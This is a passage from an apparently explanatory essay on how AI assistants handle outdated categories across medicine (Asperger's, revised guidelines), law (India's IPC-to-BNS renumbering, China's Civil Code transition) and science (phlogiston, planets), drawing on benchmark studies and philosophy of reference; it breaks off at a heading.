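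One reason for the merger was that clinicians applied the old labels inconsistently. *A Multisite Study of the Clinical Diagnosis of Different Autism Spectrum Disorders* (Lord, Petkova and colleagues, 2012) compared diagnoses of 2,102 people at 12 university clinics. Patients at the different clinics had similar scores on standard tests, but the clinics differed in how often they chose each label. Whether someone was diagnosed with Asperger's therefore depended partly on where they were assessed, so an assistant can't reliably tell from a description who would have received that diagnosis.

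Under DSM-5, anyone with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis of Asperger's disorder should receive a diagnosis of autism spectrum disorder. People without an earlier diagnosis have to meet the new criteria.

Before the DSM-5 came out, researchers disagreed about how many people would meet its criteria for autism. McPartland, Reichow and Volkmar (2012), in *Sensitivity and Specificity of Proposed DSM-5 Diagnostic Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, applied a draft of the criteria to records from a 1990s field trial. About 61% of the people with an autism-related diagnosis qualified, but only 25% of those with Asperger's did. Huerta, Bishop and colleagues (2012), in *Application of DSM-5 Criteria for Autism Spectrum Disorder*, examined 4,453 children with autism-related diagnoses and found that 91% qualified.

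The methods explain at least part of the difference. The field trial's checklist was written for the older criteria, so it had no entries for some of the behaviour that DSM-5 counts. Huerta and colleagues used detailed interviews with parents and direct observations of the children. Their figure is probably the better guide for children, but it covers all the old diagnoses together and doesn't show how many adults with Asperger's would qualify today.

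This uncertainty matters for estimates of how common autism is, but it shouldn't affect what an assistant tells someone with an existing diagnosis. If a user writes, "I was diagnosed with Asperger's in 2005. Am I still autistic under the new rules?", the answer is yes, if the diagnosis was well established. An assistant that missed this rule might compare the user's traits with the DSM-5 criteria and suggest that the diagnosis had lapsed.

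Many people also identify as "Aspies" or as having "Asperger's". The philosopher Ian Hacking argued that labels can change the people who carry them. An identity does not end when a manual drops a diagnosis. Others reject the name, especially since Czech (2018) documented, in *Hans Asperger, National Socialism, and "Race Hygiene" in Nazi-Era Vienna*, that Asperger had cooperated with the Nazi programme that killed disabled children. An assistant can't tell from the word alone how a user feels about the name. The best default is to keep the user's own term and add "autism spectrum disorder" when they need it, for example to apply for services or read a current guideline.

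DSM-5 merged Asperger's syndrome into autism spectrum disorder, which it codes as F84.0, and the WHO's ICD-11 merged them too. But ICD-10-CM kept a separate code for Asperger's, F84.5. An assistant should therefore find out which system a record uses before it tells a medical coder that Asperger's is no longer a separate diagnosis.

A careless translation harms researchers most. Suppose a researcher asks how common intellectual disability is among people with Asperger's. The old definition ruled out a significant cognitive delay, so the answer is close to zero. The figure for autism spectrum disorder would be much higher, but the researcher didn't ask about that group. The assistant should keep the old category here and explain why.

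DSM-5 lets clinicians specify that a person has autism "without accompanying intellectual impairment" and without language impairment, which comes closer to the old diagnosis of Asperger's. But the DSM-5 specifier describes the person's current language ability, whereas the DSM-IV criterion concerned language development in early childhood. Someone who spoke late and then caught up could fit the DSM-5 description without ever having qualified for Asperger's.

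### Whether models know which guidance applied when

Most changes in medical advice don't change the name of the disease. An assistant still needs to distinguish current advice from older advice, for instance when a patient asks whether the treatment they received in 2018 was standard at the time. Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026) built a test of this, TempoMed-Bench, in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*. They collected successive versions of clinical guidelines and found 721 differences between current and older versions.

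Guan and colleagues turned each difference into a multiple-choice question. The options were the current guideline's recommendation, the old guideline's recommendation, two plausible but wrong answers, and "I don't know". The researchers first asked for the current recommendation, then changed the year in the question so that the old one became the right answer.

The models were only 25% to 54% as accurate on the old guidance as on the current guidance. In one comparison, GPT-5, a model from 2025, scored 79.7% on current guidance and 37.7% on old guidance. GPT-4.1 scored 78.1% and 27.4%, and the second score is about what it would get by guessing among the four medical options.

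Guan and colleagues suggest that models may lose old recommendations during training. Models may also retain the recommendations but give too little weight to the year. The scores don't show which explanation is correct. In Huang and colleagues' study of Chinese law, models could usually identify which version a provision came from but still applied the wrong one, so the second explanation is plausible here too.

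Search tools helped only modestly. Guan and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 access to two systems that look up medical literature. The effect on accuracy ranged from a loss of about 3 percentage points to a gain of 14. The largest gain was for GPT-5 on old guidance, but it still answered only 51.9% of those questions correctly. In one failure the team examined, the model found the right guideline, but a web search also returned documents that conflicted with it.

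In another experiment, the researchers asked models whether they agreed with an old recommendation and with the new one, repeating the question for each year from 2000 to 2026. A model passed if its answers switched in the year of the update. GPT-5 did this in 3.6% of cases, and in 78% its answers changed back and forth without a clear pattern.

This test is very strict because a pass requires 54 consistent answers. A model that got each answer right 98% of the time, with independent errors, would pass only about a third of the time. Some questions also concern years before even the older guideline existed, so the right answer isn't obvious. The multiple-choice results are better evidence that models struggle with old guidance.

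### Recognising a revision and applying it

An assistant can know that a recommendation has changed and still give wrong advice. For example, the editorial *From PCOS to PMOS* explains that the 2023 guideline lets doctors measure anti-Müllerian hormone (AMH) in the blood instead of doing an ovarian ultrasound, but only in adults, because neither test is reliable in adolescents. Doctors also shouldn't use both tests on the same patient, since that leads to overdiagnosis.

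Suppose a 16-year-old asks whether she needs an ultrasound, and an assistant replies, "No, under the 2023 guideline you can have an AMH blood test instead." The assistant knows about the revision but has given her bad advice. To answer correctly, it also needs to know whom the change covers and which earlier guidance still holds, and apply both to her case.

Zeng and colleagues measured this gap with ChronoEvo, a benchmark of 1,709 revisions to clinical recommendations. They drew on the same collection of guidelines as TempoMed-Bench but gave the models the old recommendation and the new evidence, so the models did not have to rely on memory. They used GPT-5 to judge whether each updated recommendation recognised the revision, was clinically correct, and fully incorporated every important part of the change.

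All 14 models recognised revisions more often than they fully incorporated them. Even GPT-5.6 Sol, the strongest, recognised revisions in 98.0% of cases but fully incorporated them in only 77.9%. Its answers were clinically correct in 91.6% of cases, so at least 13.7% of its answers were correct but incomplete. The 20-point gap therefore overstates how often its advice was wrong.

The smaller Qwen3-4B had more trouble, especially when one recommendation replaced another. It recognised 94.5% of the replacements but fully incorporated only 41.1%, compared with 72.0% of the changes that simply removed a recommendation. This may be because a removal only requires the model to drop the old advice, while a replacement also requires it to state the new advice with all its conditions. There were only 73 replacements, though, and the differences across all 12 types of revision could have arisen by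 chance.

Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to give the new evidence priority over the old recommendation. The share of answers that kept outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3%, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%, but full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%. The instruction helps a model use the new advice instead of the old, but it does little to keep the model from leaving out a condition of the new advice. Longer recommendations, which tend to have more conditions, were also harder to incorporate fully.

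Two doctors checked 300 of the answers and found a similar gap, with 92.3% recognising the revision but 52.0% fully incorporating it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 61 were clinically wrong. The doctors were somewhat stricter than GPT-5, which had accepted 57.3% of the same answers as complete. Their check matters because GPT-5 had also extracted and verified the revisions in the benchmark, so any systematic error it made could have affected every stage.

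The information an assistant needs depends on what changed. For PMOS, it needs little beyond the new name and the fact that the criteria stayed the same. For MASLD, it also needs the risk factors and alcohol limits in the new definition. An assistant that answers "NAFLD is now called MASLD" and then gives the old definition has recognised the change without applying it.

### Why another study seems to find the opposite

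TempoMed-Bench suggests that models are worse at old medical knowledge than at new, but an earlier study, *Facts Fade Fast* (Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes, 2025), found the opposite. It turned reviews by Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical research, into a set of 16,501 questions called MedRevQA. Models had to classify each claim as supported by the evidence, refuted by it or lacking sufficient evidence. Average scores were lower for reviews from every year after 2016 than for reviews from any year before 2016.

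"Old" has a different meaning in the two studies. Vladika and colleagues sorted questions by the year of the review, and most of the reviews had never been updated, so an old review could still be current. Guan and colleagues asked for old recommendations that a newer guideline had changed.

The studies agree that models do worse on more recent knowledge. Guan and colleagues found that accuracy on current guidance declined gradually for more recent guidelines, without a sharp drop at the models' knowledge cutoffs. Both teams suspect that older findings are easier because more people have written about them. Vladika and colleagues checked this in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, and found more mentions of older reviews.

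| Study | What the model receives | What it has to give |
|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues | A question that names a guideline and its year | The recommendation in that version |
| Zeng and colleagues | The old recommendation and evidence from the new guideline | The complete updated recommendation |
| Vladika and colleagues | A medical question without a date or documents | The conclusion of a review |

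Vladika and colleagues also made a smaller set, MedChangeQA, from 512 questions on which Cochrane had changed its conclusion. In 2011, for example, its reviewers thought the evidence was too weak to say whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. By 2019 they had found some support for a small benefit. Six of the eight models matched the outdated conclusions better than the latest ones, and the models gave the outdated conclusion for 32% to 41% of the questions.

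This result is only weak evidence that the models are biased toward outdated conclusions. On a measure that combines precision and recall, GPT-4o scored 34.1 out of 100 against the outdated conclusions and 31.1 against the latest. Random guessing among three answers would score about 33. The models may have been slightly biased toward the old conclusions, but mostly they answered poorly on both versions.

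None of the three studies tests how a model handles the names PMOS and MASLD. Zeng and colleagues deliberately left out changes that affected only wording, so a renaming like PMOS would not count as a revision. The Cochrane reviews end in January 2024, more than two years before PMOS got its name. A model could score well on all three benchmarks and still tell a patient that PMOS is a different disease from PCOS.

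## Which version of a legal category governs a case

Unlike doctors, who normally follow current guidelines, courts often have to apply repealed laws, because a new law usually leaves earlier events under the old one. An assistant that always replaces a repealed legal category with its successor will get some cases wrong, which can change a prison sentence or an inheritance.

### The date that decides

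Under the principle of *non-retroactivity*, the law in force when an event happened governs it, even if the trial or the user's question comes later. This protects people from rules they could not have known about when they acted. Huang and colleagues give the example of a Chinese court that hears a dispute in 2023 about a guarantee from 2016. The guarantee predates the 2021 Civil Code, so the earlier law normally still governs it.

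Some cases involve events with different dates. Suppose two Chinese companies signed a supply contract in 2019, and the supplier missed one delivery in 2020 and another in 2022. Under transition rules issued by China's Supreme People's Court, the Civil Code applies to an old contract when the dispute concerns performance after the Code took effect. The Contract Law therefore governs the first missed delivery and the Code governs the second. An assistant that looked only at the date of signing would apply the wrong law to the second.

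As exceptions, the same rules let courts apply the Code to earlier events if that better protects the parties' lawful rights, or if the old law had no rule on the matter and the Code added one. Judges may also use the Code's more specific provisions to explain a decision that the old law still governs. The date of an event therefore does not always determine which version applies. For example, the Code lets the children of a dead brother or sister inherit in their parent's place, while the earlier Succession Law gave this right only to the descendants of a dead child. If a niece asks about an uncle who died in 2019, the assistant has to check whether an exception covers her before telling her that she inherits nothing.

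Criminal law leaves less room for exceptions that hurt the accused. Article 20(1) of India's Constitution, for instance, forbids courts from imposing a heavier penalty than the law allowed at the time of the offence.

### India's new section numbers

On 1 July 2024, the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) replaced the Indian Penal Code (IPC) of 1860. The IPC had 511 sections and the BNS has 358, according to Chambers and Partners' *Litigation 2025*. Section 358 of the BNS repeals the IPC but preserves any liability, penalty or investigation that arose under it (Tax Management India, *Section 358*). According to *Look Back and Move Forward* (2024), by the law firm AZB & Partners, the date of the crime determines which code applies, and the BNS governs acts committed on or after 1 July 2024.

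An offence committed before the new code took effect stays under the IPC, even if the police register the complaint afterwards. Chambers and Partners cite a memorandum from the state of Telangana that applies the BNS only if the offence was both committed and registered on or after 1 July 2024. A complaint registered in August 2024 about an offence in May therefore falls under the IPC.

The Allahabad High Court has published charts that match the sections of the two codes. They give these correspondences:

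| Offence | IPC section | BNS section | What the IPC number means in the BNS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder | 302 | 103 | Wounding religious feelings |
| Cheating | 415, 417, 418, 420 | 318 | No such sections |
| "Unnatural offences" | 377 | None | No such section |
| Abetting an offence by the public or by more than ten people | 117 | 57 | Causing grievous hurt |

Suppose a user asks, "What is the punishment under section 302?" If the offence took place in May 2024, section 302 of the IPC governs it, even if the trial takes place years later. The punishment for murder under that section is death or life imprisonment, plus a fine. The best response is a gloss that answers under section 302 and adds that murder is now section 103, because the user will see the new number in the news and in recent cases.

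If the offence took place in 2025, section 302 covers a different crime. LawX's *Section 302 of The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023* gives the text, which covers using words, sounds, gestures or objects with the deliberate intention of wounding another person's religious feelings. The maximum penalty is one year in prison, a fine, or both. But a user who describes a killing in 2025 and mentions "section 302" is almost certainly using the old number, so the assistant should give the punishment under section 103 and say that the number has changed. If the user is reading from a charge sheet that cites "section 302 BNS", the assistant should keep the number and explain the offence about religious feelings.

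If the user gives no date, the assistant can cover both offences in two sentences: "Section 302 of the old Indian Penal Code was murder, which carries death or life imprisonment and a fine; since July 2024 murder has been section 103, with the same punishment. Section 302 of the current code covers wounding religious feelings and carries up to one year in prison." It doesn't need to ask when a murder took place, because the punishment didn't change. But it shouldn't silently guess which offence the user means, because it could wrongly tell someone who faces at most a year in prison that they might be executed.

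*Correspondence Table and Comparison Summary of the Bhartatiya Nyaya Sanhita, 2023*, by Yadav, a police official, records no change between IPC section 302 and BNS section 103(1), which confirms that the punishment is the same. The Allahabad High Court lists section 103 among the amended provisions because Parliament added a second subsection, which covers murders by groups of five or more people on grounds such as race, caste, sex or language. Strictly, the old category split in two, but both parts carry death or life imprisonment and a fine, so the split doesn't affect a question about the punishment.

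The BNS has 358 sections, so in a question about the two codes, a higher number such as 420 or 377 can only come from the IPC. A lower number may belong to either code, and translating a number that is already current can produce nonsense. If a user asks about section 103 of the BNS and an assistant mistakes it for an IPC number, the charts will lead it to section 41, which covers when people may kill to defend their property.

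The Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS) merged the cheating provisions of the Indian Penal Code (IPC) into one section. Section 420 of the IPC covered a serious form of cheating, in which the offender dishonestly gets the victim to hand over property, while section 318 of the BNS covers cheating in general. An assistant that replaces "420" with "318" should therefore say which form the user asked about. It doesn't need to translate "420" when the user means the Indian slang for a swindler.

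Section 377 has no successor in the new code. In 2018 the Supreme Court removed consensual sex between adults of the same sex from its scope, without any change to the text, and the rest of the section stayed in force until the repeal. If a user asks whether section 377 still makes gay sex a crime, the assistant should say that it stopped doing so in 2018, not in 2024. According to PRS Legislative Research's *Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita 2023*, a brief on the bill, omitting section 377 means that the rape of a man is no longer an offence as such. But a man assaulted in May 2024 can still rely on the section, because the new code preserves liability for earlier offences. An assistant that tells him the section no longer exists would mislead him about his case, even though the statement is true of the current code.

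For some offences, the punishment also depends on the date of the offence. Yadav notes that the maximum for abetting an offence by the public or by more than ten people rose from three years to seven. An assistant that always updates outdated categories would misstate the law by telling someone accused of committing this offence in May 2024 to expect up to seven years instead of three.

Sometimes the law requires a translation. India's Ministry of Law and Justice (2024) announced on 16 July that references to the Indian Penal Code in other laws in force should be read as references to the Bharatiya Nyaya Sanhita (BNS). If a state's rules disqualify people convicted under "section 302 of the Indian Penal Code", an assistant should read that as section 103 of the BNS for a murder committed today. The notification lists Acts, ordinances, regulations, rules and orders, but not court judgments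 or charge sheets, so an assistant summarizing a 2022 judgment should keep "section 302".

Even official tables need checking. The Allahabad High Court lists IPC section 38, under which people involved in the same criminal act may be guilty of different offences, as omitted from the new code, but Yadav matches it with BNS section 3(9). The government may also bring different provisions into force on different days. Yadav notes that section 106(2), a new provision on causing death by negligence, did not take effect on 1 July 2024 with the rest of the code.

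### How models choose between old and new law

Huang and colleagues' finding that models over-apply China's Civil Code comes from TALD-Bench (Temporal Applicable-Law Determination), a benchmark they built to test this choice. They collected 51,956 Chinese civil judgments from 2022 to 2024, half of which applied the Civil Code and half the statutes it replaced. A model receives the facts and the plaintiff's claims, without the court's reasoning, and names the provisions that apply. The researchers treat the provisions the court cited as the right answer.

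The score for a case is the number of provisions the model identifies correctly and in the right version, divided by the number that either the model or the court selected. Suppose a court applied two provisions of the old Contract Law. A model names one of them correctly, gives the Civil Code's version of the other and adds an irrelevant provision. It scores 0.33, because one of the three provisions is correct. A low score can therefore come from choosing the wrong provisions as well as the wrong version.

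The main experiment tested nine models in their reasoning modes, or at a high reasoning setting, on four random samples of 100 cases from each half. GPT-5.4 did best on the old-law cases but scored only 0.237 on them, against 0.701 on the new-law cases. Claude Opus 4.6 had the widest gap, scoring 0.014 on the old-law cases and 0.820 on the new-law cases.

Most of the models' errors came from applying the wrong version of the law. Huang and colleagues sorted the errors by type and weighted them so that a case with many provisions counted no more than a case with one. Depending on the model, 69% to 94% of the weighted errors came from applying the Code where an earlier statute governed. At most 14% came from applying an earlier statute where the Code governed.

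Ignorance was not the main cause. The models usually recognised the version of 50 provisions whose content had changed substantially. Every model also scored above 0.80 on 16 two-option questions about the rules for the transition, such as which law governs a dispute over events from before the Code. Guessing would give 0.50. Sixteen questions are too few to rank the models, but a model that answers four out of five correctly and follows the rule in almost none of the real cases has trouble applying what it knows.

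The benchmark is limited to Chinese civil law, where the team had the expertise to check the answers. Two authors with legal training reviewed about 1% of the judgments, but only to confirm that the software had extracted the text correctly. If a judge applied the wrong version of the law, the benchmark's answer is also wrong. The even division between old and new law is artificial too. If most users ask about recent events, a model that prefers the newer law will be right more often than these scores suggest, but it will still be wrong for nearly everyone with an older case.

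### What a reminder changes

In the main experiment, Huang and colleagues asked the model only which provisions should apply. They then tried two hints on the old-law cases. In the weak hint, they told the model to pay attention to the timing of events and to retroactivity, but not which version to prefer. In the strong hint, they added that civil law is generally not retroactive and listed the exceptions.

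| Model | New-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, no hint | Old-law cases, weak hint | Old-law cases, strong hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.820 | 0.014 | 0.113 | 0.156 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.746 | 0.092 | 0.394 | 0.436 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.787 | 0.080 | 0.337 | 0.435 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.730 | 0.148 | 0.330 | 0.323 |
| Qwen3-80B | 0.798 | 0.028 | 0.386 | 0.512 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.765 | 0.020 | 0.350 | 0.395 |
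| LegalOne-8B | 0.800 | 0.093 | 0.280 | 0.298 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | Not reported | 0.292 | 0.264 | 0.164 |

The first seven rows show models that reason before they answer. For most of them, the weak hint accounted for most of the improvement, which suggests that they had the knowledge but failed to use it. Claude Opus 4.6 gained much less.

Qwen3-30B Instruct, a small model that answers without a reasoning stage, is the exception. Without a hint, it had the best old-law score of any model in this experiment, and both hints lowered that score. Huang and colleagues find it striking that models with stronger reasoning could not match it, but they report no new-law score for this version of the model. It may have cited the correct version of the law for each case, or it may have cited old statutes more often in general, which would have lowered its score on the new-law cases.

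The evidence for the hints has the same gap, because the researchers tested them only in cases where the old law was the right one to apply. A reminder about retroactivity could push a model towards old statutes in cases that the Code governs. Similarly, in Phan and Nguyen's study of Vietnamese addresses, adding a date corrected some answers and spoiled others. Someone should test the weak hint on new-law cases too before a developer puts it into a legal assistant.

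General reasoning ability helped models with old law only when a hint pointed them to the question of dates. Huang and colleagues measured the rank correlation between the models' old-law scores and their results on three well-known tests of science, academic knowledge and programming. A rank correlation is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. The correlations rose from between 0.15 and 0.19 without a hint to between 0.46 and 0.76 with one. These figures are rough because they come from only 13 combinations of model and setting, or ten for programming.

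To see whether hints also changed how the models reasoned, the team ran four models on their own machines and measured uncertainty about the next word wherever the reasoning mentioned a law or its period of validity. Hints raised both this uncertainty and the scores in all four. That fits the idea that models normally settle on the Code too quickly and reconsider when given a hint, but the measure can't show that reconsidering caused the better scores. In Qwen3-235B, the strong hint raised uncertainty more than the weak one but didn't improve the scores further.

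Without a hint, newer models do better on old-law cases but still score much lower on them than on new-law cases. Huang and colleagues later tested the GPT-5.6 and Claude 5.5 families. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.323 on old-law cases at its highest setting, compared with 0.014 for Opus 4.6, and 0.717 on new-law cases. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best old-law score, 0.410 at medium effort, and scored 0.682 on new-law cases. Its old-law score fell to 0.329 at maximum effort, so more reasoning did not always help.

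Medium reasoning effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on old-law cases by 0.286, from 0.124 without reasoning, but lowered its score on new-law cases by 0.106, from 0.788. If both kinds of error are equally harmful, medium effort is the better choice once more than about 27% of cases fall under the old law. A firm that handles long-running disputes may well be above that share, while a service that answers questions about new contracts is probably below it.

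### Naming the version in force on a given day

Choosing between the Civil Code and the Contract Law is relatively easy because they have different names, but many statutes keep the same name through a series of amendments. *LexKairos* (Li, Feng et al., 2026) tested eight models on nine tasks about time in Chinese law. In one task, the model had to name the version of a statute in force on a particular day. A typical question asks which version of the Arbitration Law applied on 2 March 1998.

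The best model, Gemini-3-Flash in its reasoning mode, answered 61% of these questions correctly, while several models correctly ordered four events from a case about 98% of the time. Models had much more trouble recalling a statute's history than working with dates they were given.

On average, 85% of the errors on this task had the right statute but the wrong version. GPT-5.4 often left out the label that identifies an amendment, which in this test meant naming the original law. When it reasoned first, it left out fewer labels but invented more, and its accuracy fell from 60% to 59%.

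Models did much better when they were given a version and only had to judge whether it was in force on a certain day. With reasoning, GPT-5.4 rose from 67% to 91% and Gemini-3-Flash from 64% to 93%. An assistant could therefore retrieve a list of versions and check each against the date instead of recalling the right one from memory. Researchers have trained models to search for the provision that was valid on a given date, but Huang and colleagues point out that a model still has to work out which date matters.

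LexKairos also tested deadlines for bringing a claim, using two tasks in which a model has to combine a legal time limit with the events of a case. GPT-5.4 scored about 60% on both tasks without reasoning and 70% with it. Gemini-3-Flash scored 77% and 83% without reasoning, but 74% on both with it. Small differences between models mean little because one task had only 180 cases and the other 109, as experts had to check each case by hand.

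The trouble with long reasoning was partly practical, because Qwen3.5-9B ran out of space before finishing nearly a quarter of its answers on these deadlines. Li and colleagues then gave it step-by-step instructions that legal experts had helped to write. On one task, its answers became 70% shorter, and it performed about as well as when it reasoned freely.

### When the source is wrong

Looking up the law helps only if the assistant finds the right text. *Sycophants in the Courtroom* (Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions on European Union law. Each question is about how one legal act affects an earlier one, for example by repealing it, extending its validity or making it obsolete. Seven models answered from memory, then with the two acts provided, and then with versions altered to point to a wrong answer. The alterations changed dates,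 exceptions or the relation between the acts, and the instructions let models disregard any text that seemed misleading.

The correct texts raised the models' accuracy by 21 to 36 percentage points. The altered texts lowered it far below what they scored from memory. GPT-OSS 120B, for example, scored 63% from memory, 93% with the correct acts and 13% with the altered ones. With the altered texts, six of the seven models scored below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so the false texts were leading them to wrong answers.

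Molfetta and colleagues call this sycophancy towards citations and argue that it is worse in law than in medicine, but their results support that claim for only some models. With misleading material, GPT-OSS 120B scored 55% on medical questions and 13% on legal ones, but four of the seven models did worse in medicine. The correct texts helped much more in law than in medicine, where gains were at most three points. That comparison is uneven because the legal texts were the acts the questions were based on, while the medical texts were background passages that another model had written.

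They also argue that larger models are easier to mislead, but comparisons within model families give this little support. With altered legal texts, the 20B and 120B GPT-OSS models scored almost the same, and the larger Qwen-3 model resisted being misled slightly better than the smaller one. GPT-OSS 120B did score lower than the much smaller Qwen-3 8B, which got 20%, but these models come from different developers and differ in more than size.

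A model that trusts a convincing forgery of a statute makes a mistake that a lawyer with no other copy might also make. The result with partly wrong material is more worrying for everyday use. When the researchers altered only a fifth of the passages, GPT-OSS 20B scored 36%, compared with 54% from memory. An assistant that searches for "section 302" and receives the current Indian code alongside a few pages on the old one faces a related problem, except that both texts are genuine and only one applies. Molfetta and colleagues did not test that situation, and Huang and colleagues gave their models no search tool.

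## What users refer to when they use abandoned scientific terms

A repealed law still has a text that an assistant can look up, but an abandoned scientific term may refer to nothing, or to something real that earlier scientists described wrongly. An assistant has to work out what the user's question is about before it chooses between the old category and the new one.

"Phlogiston" belongs to a theory of burning that chemists gave up around the end of the eighteenth century, and no single term has replaced it. "Planet" is still in use, but the International Astronomical Union narrowed its definition in 2006. Under that definition, a planet orbits the Sun, has enough gravity to pull itself into a nearly round shape, and has cleared other bodies from the neighbourhood of its orbit. Pluto fails the last condition, so astronomers now class it as a dwarf planet.

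*Clostridium difficile* is a bacterium that causes severe diarrhoea, often after antibiotic treatment. In 2016 microbiologists moved it to a new genus, *Clostridioides*. Because the new name also starts with C, doctors could keep saying "C. diff".

A "visual learner" is a pupil who supposedly learns best from pictures. *Why educators endorse a neuromyth* separates two ideas that the term combines. People do prefer to receive information in particular ways, but it doesn't follow that they learn better that way. No authority ever withdrew the term, and most people still accept the theory behind it. In a 2017 survey, *Dispelling the Myth*, 93% of the general public and 76% of educators agreed that people learn better in their preferred style.

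### Vocabularies that do not match term by term

The historian and philosopher Thomas Kuhn came to the problem by reading old scientific texts that seemed to contain nonsense. In *Dubbing and Redubbing*, he gives the example of the term "energy element" in the physicist Max Planck's early papers. Modern readers take it to mean an indivisible packet of energy, but before 1907 Planck meant only a mental division of a continuous range. Such texts begin to make sense once the reader recovers the older meaning.

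Kuhn called two theories *incommensurable* if no common language can express both in full. McDonough (2003) recounts that over the last fifteen years of his career, Kuhn increasingly traced the problem to kind terms, words for types of thing such as "dog", "gold" or "planet". *The Road Since Structure* (Kuhn, 1990) proposes a "no-overlap principle", under which two kinds in one vocabulary may share members only if one kind contains the other. "Dog" and "mammal" can share members because every dog is a mammal, but "dog" and "cat" cannot. If people found an animal that was both a dog and a cat, they would have to redraw part of their classification rather than just add a word.

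Two vocabularies become incommensurable where their categories overlap without either containing the other. Ptolemaic astronomers counted the Sun and the Moon as planets, Copernicans counted the Earth instead, and both counted Mars and Jupiter. Kuhn concludes that nobody can state the Copernican claim "planets travel around the sun" in Ptolemy's terms. A list of the bodies that circle the Sun would come close, but it would not settle whether a newly discovered body belonged on it. The IAU's change was much milder, because all eight current planets were among the previous nine and an astronomer can describe both versions in the same vocabulary.

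Phlogiston is a harder case. Phlogiston theorists thought that a metal was a compound of phlogiston and a *calx*, the powder left when the metal is strongly heated. Modern chemists regard the metal as an element and the calx as a compound, the metal's oxide. When someone heats a calx with charcoal and recovers the metal, the calx gains phlogiston according to the old theory and loses oxygen according to the new one. An assistant that only replaced "calx" with "oxide" would leave the rest of the explanation backwards.

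The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* describes incommensurability as a failure of translation between small groups of terms that scientists define through one another. Other words in a text about phlogiston, such as "mercury", "jar" and "flame", need no special treatment.

Kuhn thought modern readers could still understand such a text. A historian can learn the old vocabulary like a foreign language, and then use either vocabulary without being able to translate between them. Kuhn borrows an example from the linguist John Lyons. "The cat sat on the mat" has no exact French equivalent because French divides floor coverings differently, into *tapis*, *paillasson*, *carpette* and others. Someone who speaks both languages still fully understands the sentence.

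An assistant that can use both outdated and modern scientific terms must keep track of which vocabulary the conversation is in. If it tells a user that a burning candle "releases phlogiston, which combines with oxygen", it mixes the two, and the claim is wrong according to both phlogiston theory and modern chemistry.

### Referring to something while describing it wrongly

Unlike Kuhn's account, which ties a term to its place in a vocabulary, the *causal theory of reference* ties it to something in the world. In this theory, which Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s, someone first attaches a name to a thing, or to a sample of a kind of thing, and others learn the name from earlier speakers. They all refer to whatever the name was first attached to, even if everything they believe about it is false.

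An assistant can easily interpret "C. diff" because the term still refers to the same organism. Doctors in 1990 placed the bacterium in what is now considered the wrong genus, but they were talking about the organism that laboratories now report as *Clostridioides difficile*. PCOS also still refers to the same condition, despite its misleading name.

The causal theory has trouble when a sample fits several kinds equally well. The oxygen in a jar is also a gas, a chemical element and something that helps things burn, so pointing at the jar does not settle which of these the new name covers. "Planet" has the same problem. The nine bodies that astronomers called planets in 2000 were all round objects orbiting the Sun, a kind that also includes Ceres, the largest asteroid. Eight of the nine also dominate their orbits, a kind that excludes Pluto. The causal theory alone does not determine whether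 "Pluto is a planet" was true in 2000 or a mistake that astronomers later corrected.

In *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973), Hartry Field argued that Newton's word "mass" fits two quantities that relativity distinguishes. One stays the same however fast an object moves, and the other grows with its speed. Some of Newton's statements hold for the first and some for the second, so neither seems right as the only thing "mass" referred to. Field concluded that the word partly referred to both.

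Kuhn objects that scientists sometimes rename whole groups of things at once, so the chain back to the first naming no longer determines what a word covers. He denies that "water" always meant H₂O. Mid-eighteenth-century chemists treated being liquid as essential to water, so their term excluded ice and steam, which are also H₂O.

Phlogiston raises the opposite worry, that a term can refer too easily. If the word named "whatever makes things burn", then the phlogiston theorists were talking about oxygen all along. But they believed that a burning body releases phlogiston, when in fact it combines with oxygen. A theory of reference that hides this difference is of little use to someone who wants to know what they believed.

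### Kitcher's answer: look at each use

Philip Kitcher combined the two approaches in *Theories, Theorists and Theoretical Change* (1978). He argued that a scientific term can refer to different things on different occasions. An *initiating event* fixes what each use of the term refers to. This event may be an encounter with a sample, as in the causal theory, or someone's decision to use the word for whatever fits a description. Kitcher called the full set of events that can fix a term's reference its *reference potential*.

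His main example is "dephlogisticated air", the name that the English chemist Joseph Priestley gave to a gas he produced by heating the red calx of mercury. Consider two statements of the kind Priestley made:

1. After breathing dephlogisticated air, his chest felt light and easy for some time.
2. Dephlogisticated air is air from which the phlogiston has gone.

Priestley made the first statement because he had produced a gas and inhaled it. The gas was mostly oxygen, so "dephlogisticated air" refers to oxygen here, and a modern reader can replace the phrase with "oxygen" and get a sensible report. In the second statement, Priestley was explaining what the gas was, so the phrase refers to whatever fits the description "air without the substance that burning releases." Burning releases no such substance, so the phrase refers to nothing, and replacing it with "oxygen" would turn his explanation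 into a false statement that he never made.

Kitcher used the philosopher Richard Grandy's *principle of humanity* to choose between possible events. An interpreter should prefer the reading that best explains why the speaker, given their beliefs and situation, would have said those words, even if the speaker was wrong on that reading.

The same steps work for a question that someone might type today: "Why did Priestley's mouse live so long in dephlogisticated air?" The user has probably read about Priestley's 1775 experiment, in which a mouse survived for half an hour in a closed vessel. Priestley had expected a mouse to survive about a quarter of an hour in ordinary air. The phrase traces back to the gas in the vessel, which was oxygen, so the answer is that the mouse had more oxygen to breathe. An assistant that replied "dephlogisticated air doesn't exist" would have traced the phrase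 to the wrong event.

Now suppose the user asks, "How much phlogiston is there in charcoal?" The word "phlogiston" was tied to a description rather than a sample, and nothing fits that description. The assistant can still explain that phlogiston theorists considered charcoal very rich in phlogiston because it burns away almost completely. Since that answer describes the theory, the assistant should also mention that phlogiston does not exist, unless the user clearly knows this already.

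### Replies to Kitcher

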